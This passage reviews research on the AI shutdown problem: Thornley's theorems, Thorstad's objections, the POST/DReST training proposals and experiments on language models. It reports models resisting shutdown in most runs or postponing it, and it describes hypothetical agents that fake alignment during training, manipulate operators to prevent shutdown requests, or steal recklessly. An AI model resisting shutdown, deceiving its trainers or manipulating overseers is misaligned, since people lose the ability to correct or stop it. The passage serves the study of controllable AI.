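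The remaining condition is completeness, which the Second and Third Theorems both assume. With preferential gaps, the fact-finding agent could prefer five facts to four in any two lives of equal length and still have no preference in any of the 36 short-long pairs. It could still lack a preference after one life in a pair was improved. An agent might therefore violate completeness without becoming worse at comparing results. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops this idea into a proposal for training agents.

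### An agent that hears a request

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof of the First Theorem but denies that the theorem describes the case people worry about. He compares the agent to his dog, which prefers to eat something foul it has picked up on a walk, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. Thorstad thinks the theorem describes only preferences like the dog's before the command, because nobody has asked Thornley's agent to shut down.

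He adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human may ask the agent to stop before it chooses between Prevent, Leave and Cause. A request can change the agent's beliefs. People rarely ask for an urgent shutdown without a reason, so the agent should now think carrying on is more likely to end badly, and it may come to prefer shutting down. The off-switch game depends on the same effect. A request can also change the agent's preferences, even if its forecasts stay the same. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes is not indifferent between complying with a request and defying it, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

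The first change is consistent with the theorem. An agent that comes to prefer the pressed outcome will choose Cause, as the theorem predicts, and that may be what people want after a sincere request. But the change works only if the agent cares about the harm people are warning it about, and Carey's robot with the sign error did not. The second change amounts to the aversion that Thornley hoped for but doubted. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise be disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop, and that nobody has shown it would be.

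In the paper on his own solution, Thornley gives three reasons for expecting imperfect alignment that bear on that reply. Designers may reward the wrong behaviour, since it is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent is doing what they want. An agent may also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. And an agent that has learned a wrong goal and understands its situation may pretend to have the right one during training so that it can pursue the wrong goal later.

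Thorstad grants that agents will not always do what people want, but he thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would care so little about people that it would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His dog often disobeys him, he writes, but "he will not eat me." This is a fair point about catastrophe, the subject of his paper. Thornley's problem is broader, because it also covers agents that resist shutdown when much less is at stake, and what agents do before anyone asks them to stop. An agent that respects requests to stop can still have a reason to prevent people from making them.

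### What models do when told to stop

Experiments on current models can at least show how much an instruction to allow shutdown affects their behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad examines in detail, gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

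Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar experiment on three models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions made clear how to comply and that shutdown took priority, even when the models were told they would be wiped and replaced. They also complied every time they were told to shut down after finishing the task. The original behaviour therefore looks like an attempt to resolve conflicting instructions in favour of the task, and it gives little evidence of a drive to survive.

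Thorstad thinks these results support his view that requests matter. He also points out that no model in Schlatter's study was doing anything harmful, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that survived an explicit instruction. The results are less reassuring about the argument behind the coffee robot, because that argument doesn't depend on a survival drive. A model that resists shutdown because it has problems left to solve is treating staying on as an instrumental goal. The clearer instructions worked by giving it another goal that took priority, and designers have to think of such instructions in advance.

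In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested seven newer models 63,000 times. They inserted one of six shutdown requests at various points in recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, then observed how the model under test responded. The model could first ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed the shutdown, refused it or continued the task.

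| Setting | Non-compliance, all models | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software projects) | 0.8% | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |
| SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers) | 1.4% | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had non-compliance rates of at most 0.3 per cent in all three settings. In a smaller set of runs on the first two settings, where the models could not verify the request, non-compliance rose in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and setting. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's from zero to 23 per cent.

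Some of that increase may be proper caution, since an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues planted unauthorised shutdown requests in the files and data the models were reading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 out of 32, while Qwen stopped for none. A low rate of non-compliance can therefore mean that a model stops when its operators tell it to, or that it stops when anyone does.

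Another AI system sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason the model gave. On Terminal-Bench 2, the model described the request as suspicious in 39 per cent of them and put the task first in 22 per cent. On SWE-chat, it put the task first in 26 per cent. It had verified the signature before 61 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, so doubt about who sent the request cannot explain most of them. But in 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat cases, the model agreed to stop and then selected the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. On SWE-bench Verified, the model gave no reason in about half of the non-compliant responses.

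None of the named categories is a wish to stay on for its own sake. The reasons about unfinished work fit the coffee robot's motive well, but a model's explanation is only more of its output, and Biyani and colleagues say their labels do not establish why the model acted. Thornley also counts something as a preference only if the agent reliably chooses it, so a model that carries on in one test out of ten has shown no preference for doing so. The rate of 88 to 95 per cent in Schlatter's first condition, where the models had no instruction to allow the shutdown, comes much closer.

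The models in ShutdownMod also pursued only the goals in their instructions, so the results don't show how a model would respond if it had acquired a different goal in training. Each test began when the request arrived, so a model that had manipulated its operator into never sending one (the choice labelled Prevent in the First Theorem) would have scored as fully compliant.

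## Incomplete preferences: training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down

Thornley's own solution is to train agents whose preferences are incomplete, which he illustrates with ice cream. On Monday, he picks at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday, he picks at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. On Wednesday, only the two mints are available, and he always takes the one with chips. We can't describe these choices by giving each flavour a score, because pistachio would have to score the same as both mints while mint with chips scored higher than plain mint. Thornley has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint, which means that he prefers neither and still prefers neither when chips improve the mint.

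"Preference" here still describes only behaviour, and an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random. Designers can therefore try to remove a preference by training the agent to choose at random.

Thornley wants agents to satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A POST-agent that cares only about paperclips would choose at random between a short life with four paperclips and a long one with five thousand. In the ice-cream case, Thornley would choose the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint, but making a trajectory better or worse never gives a POST-agent a preference between different lengths. He first called his plan the Incomplete Preferences Proposal and later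 renamed it the POST-Agents Proposal, partly because people often misunderstand incomplete preferences.

Thornley intends POST as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to make an agent do what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both of those aims depend on complicated facts about people. For example, delaying shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but delaying it by satisfying the user does not. Trajectory length is much easier to observe and reward correctly. POST also allows the agent almost any preferences between trajectories of equal length, so it could hold even if the agent had learned the wrong goal.

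### From POST to allowing shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long lives need not resist shutdown half the time, because a capable agent in the real world never chooses between lives whose length is certain. Resisting might leave a 1 per cent chance of an early shutdown and not resisting a 99 per cent chance, but short and long lives both remain possible either way. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never raise that probability by conditionalization, and might accept any bet against that length, however bad. POST doesn't make an agent choose at random between lotteries that cover the same lengths, so the agent can still prefer one of them.

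Thornley uses the ice-cream shop again to show how a POST-agent will choose. A customer is about to get a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by the spin of a wheel, and has no preference among the flavours. For a dollar, the server will bias the wheel towards whichever flavour the customer names. The customer keeps the dollar, having no reason to pay to make one flavour more likely than another. A POST-agent likewise has no preference about the length of its life. Thornley proves that if it also refuses deals of this kind, and meets three further conditions he expects of competent agents, it satisfies Neutrality, which means it never gives anything up to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. More exactly, if two lotteries cover the same lengths of life, and one is at least as good given each length and better given at least one, the agent chooses that one.

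Suppose that designers have failed to give an agent the right goal, and it cares only about paperclips. People want to shut it down. Resisting would cost it one paperclip now but make a longer life much more likely:

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

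An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting whether its life is short or long, so it always allows shutdown.

### When resisting costs nothing

The proof works only if, for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for the agent given each length and better given at least one. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because the agent could use the resources that resisting would take to pursue its goal instead. Designers can also make resisting less attractive by giving the agent an aversion to it. Even an aversion too weak to protect the switch by itself would help, because it would make resisting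 slightly worse for the agent at every length.

He discusses several exceptions. For example, an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that site was the most convenient. It would not be trying to protect the button, so several independent switches should be enough to deal with such accidents.

The case is harder if an agent would learn that it is powerful by resisting shutdown and surviving. Given a long life, it might then expect to make ten paperclips if it had resisted but only three if it had allowed shutdown. Neither action is better for both short and long lives, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley answers that the agent would put as little as possible into resisting. In his example, a low-effort attempt raises its chance of a longer life only from 0.1 to 0.1001. The agent wants the information its survival would give, so it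 has no reason to pick a method that works. But a low-effort method might still work, and Thornley's answer depends on people being able to notice the attempt and stop it.

POST does not by itself stop an agent from building other agents that resist shutdown on its behalf. Exact copies of the agent would share its neutrality. To build an equally capable helper that was not neutral, the agent would probably have to set up its own training process. Thornley thinks people could watch for that more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

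### Long-term plans and reckless ones

A useful agent must be able to give up something now for a larger gain later, and Neutrality doesn't determine when it should. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can either take $1 now or invest and receive $3 at the next step if it is still running. Investing is better only if the agent runs long enough to collect the $3.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent works out the expected utility of each action given each possible length, adds up the results, and ignores how likely the action makes each length. With two lengths, it chooses X over Y if

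u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂)

Here X₁ is what the agent gets from X if its life is short, X₂ is what it gets if its life is long, and u₁ and u₂ measure utility within short lives and within long lives, respectively. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

The derivation assumes that the agent behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser among lotteries of any single length. Designers then have to set how much payoffs at one length count relative to payoffs at another, by training the agent to be exactly indifferent between certain gambles. If they make a dollar in a short life count for half as much as a dollar in a long one, the agent plans as if the short life were half as likely as the long one. It never plans as if it could change those odds. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance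 of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save money, but wouldn't pay for protection.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ranks every pair of lotteries that cover the same lengths. Thornley expects a deployed agent to face only choices of this kind, so its preferences are complete in practice. The gaps appear only in the choices its trainers give it, and they lead it to ignore the odds of each length later.

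Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless, as the person in his comparison might be. Suppose the money-making agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance of early shutdown. If it survives, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work brings in $100 on average and stealing brings in $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley argues that it then lets people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law, and that they can repeat this for each new fault. Retraining doesn't help if the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

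His agents can also manage the news, as utility-indifferent agents do. In one example, the agent has earned $2 and might earn $3 more, but people will probably shut it down before it can. If it builds a robot in advance to resist shutdown in just that case, its expected earnings given a late shutdown rise from $2.50 to $3.33, while its earnings given an early one stay at $2. It builds the robot if the robot is free, but not if it costs $1. Thornley expects agents will seldom be able to bind themselves so cheaply, and that the cheapest ways to do so will be easy to see.

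### Training agents to choose at random

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same short game many times without being able to remember earlier rounds, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same trajectory length. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin worth c is

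λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of this length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set at 0.9 in the main experiment. If the agent chose the long life in the first two rounds, choosing it again in the third multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing the short life multiplies it by about 1.11. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't tell which round it is in, so it does best by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as much as possible in a life of that length.

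The researchers tested this on simple agents moving around a small grid. Each game lasted four steps, or eight if the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown and gave it time to reach a more valuable coin. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always pressed the button, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Neutrality, scored from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (an even split between two), averaged 0.99 for DReST agents and 0.20 for the others. Usefulness is the share of available coins an agent collects given its chosen length. DReST agents scored 0.90 and the others 0.94.

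These agents learned each grid separately. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones, using two learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. On the new grids, DReST agents scored 0.742 for usefulness with either algorithm, while ordinary agents scored 0.667 with PPO and 0.635 with A2C. The paper reports gains of 11 and 18 per cent, though the published scores give about 17 for the second. Ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely. For neutrality, DReST agents scored 0.747 with PPO and 0.769 with A2C, and ordinary agents scored zero.

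The team also tested language models, starting with a small one, Llama-3.2-3B. On each of 100 prompts, the model could get a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer to delay shutdown. DReST training cut how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

Later experiments used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training prompt offered four options: the best and worst with an early shutdown, and the best and worst with a late one. DReST rewarded the models for choosing at random between the best early-shutdown option and the best late-shutdown option. The models then answered 500 prompts of a kind not used in training, with the same structure as the paperclip example. In these prompts, influencing the time of shutdown raised the expected score overall but lowered it for each shutdown time.

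| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before → after | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

This supports Thornley's prediction that training for POST also produces Neutrality, because the models' training included no choices of this second kind. The effect is incomplete, since a fully neutral agent would never have influenced shutdown on these prompts. In control tests, Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when that gave a better score at every length, as a neutral agent should. Llama had become reluctant to do so even then, so part of its improvement may be a general reluctance to change the shutdown time.

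Both models are far smaller than the leading systems, and the prompts set out the scores and probabilities and asked for one choice from a short list. A deployed agent would have to recognise for itself that an action affects when people will shut it down. The experiments also did not test whether POST restrains a model that has been given a harmful goal, which is the situation POST is for. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that making POST robust could be as hard as aligning the agent.

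### Do incomplete preferences invite losing trades?

A customer with Thornley's tastes in ice cream might swap mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint. The customer has no preference between the two flavours in either swap, but ends up with something worse than they had at the start. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into strategies that are worse by their own standards. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences, and could then acquire a preference about when it is shut down.

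Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answers with a rule for sequential choices. Of the plans acceptable now, the agent avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. The customer who gave up mint with chips may keep the pistachio but won't then accept plain mint. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Thornley makes the simpler point that an agent can form a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call it irrational to let past events affect one's preferences in this way, but Thornley replies that designers only need agents to be able to do it.

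The customer now refuses to swap pistachio for plain mint, just as someone who preferred pistachio would, so the gaps might seem to close gradually. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it still chose the hay arbitrarily. For an agent that meets options it had never considered, Petersen proves that gaps close only when new options appear, and that some always remain.

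These results show that an agent can keep its preferential gaps without losing out, but not that training will produce an agent that follows the rule. Thornley also points out that neutral agents violate Independence, which requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Violating Independence can also expose an agent to losing trades, and this problem remains in deployment, where the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley concedes that an agent might alter its preferences to avoid such losses, but expects this to be difficult, costly and easy for people to notice.

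### The cost of ignoring length

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their work. In his version of the coin game, a life lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a DReST agent presses it only half the time and so collects fewer coins. Putting more coins within reach in the longer life can make this loss arbitrarily large. The usefulness score doesn't measure the loss, because it compares the agent's performance only with the best possible for the length of life the agent has chosen.

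He compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off having kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does the best it can given each possible shutdown time and ignores its ability to delay shutdown.

Thornley had already considered a puzzle of this kind. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether the windscreen is intact or smashed when you return, you will wish you had kept the $10. But you should pay if that makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, because you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. A POST-agent has no matching preference for two paperclips and a long life over one paperclip and a short life, so it makes no mistake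 by its own standards when it allows shutdown.

That answers the charge of bad reasoning, but the user may still end up worse off, as the stealing example shows. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful because most good work doesn't require an agent to control its own shutdown. Neutral agents can invest for the long term. They can also look after themselves in ordinary ways, because the length of a trajectory depends only on when the agent receives the shutdown signal. A neutral rubbish-collecting robot will wait for a gap in the traffic, since being hit by a car would leave it useless without shortening its trajectory.

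Training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down therefore lowers their performance most in jobs where they would do much better by acting to stay on. Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, and they plan to test everyday usefulness. Thorstad also argues that the loss in performance is worth accepting only if agents would otherwise resist shutdown in dangerous situations.

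### Incomplete preferences in the human

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model the human as the one with incomplete preferences. They rework the off-switch game so that the robot first learns what the human wants from examples of her choices. They prove that if she sometimes errs, a robot that settles on a single estimate of her preferences and ignores its uncertainty about them will never defer to her.

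Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and often require people to pick one. Someone who cares about two conflicting things may weigh them differently each time and so reverse her choice. The robot takes these reversals as errors, which gives it a reason not to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues show that this reason disappears if she can say that she finds the two answers incomparable.

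They need a third ingredient to secure shutdown, so they rank obeying the shutdown instruction strictly above the task, much as Nayebi does. No amount of work can then outweigh obedience, which is what "non-Archimedean" means in their title. A fixed bonus for obedience would fail if the robot could gain more than the bonus by completing enough further tasks, and an infinite bonus would leave it unable to tell good work from bad. They prove that the resulting robot never blocks a shutdown it has been told to accept and never causes one it has been told to avoid.

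This robot prefers to obey, so the result doesn't support POST, under which the agent has no preference about when it is shut down. The robot's preference is closer to the trained aversion that Thornley thought might be too narrow or too weak. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such a preference into a real system. Their model also fixes the human's instruction before the robot acts, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that persuades her not to give the instruction.
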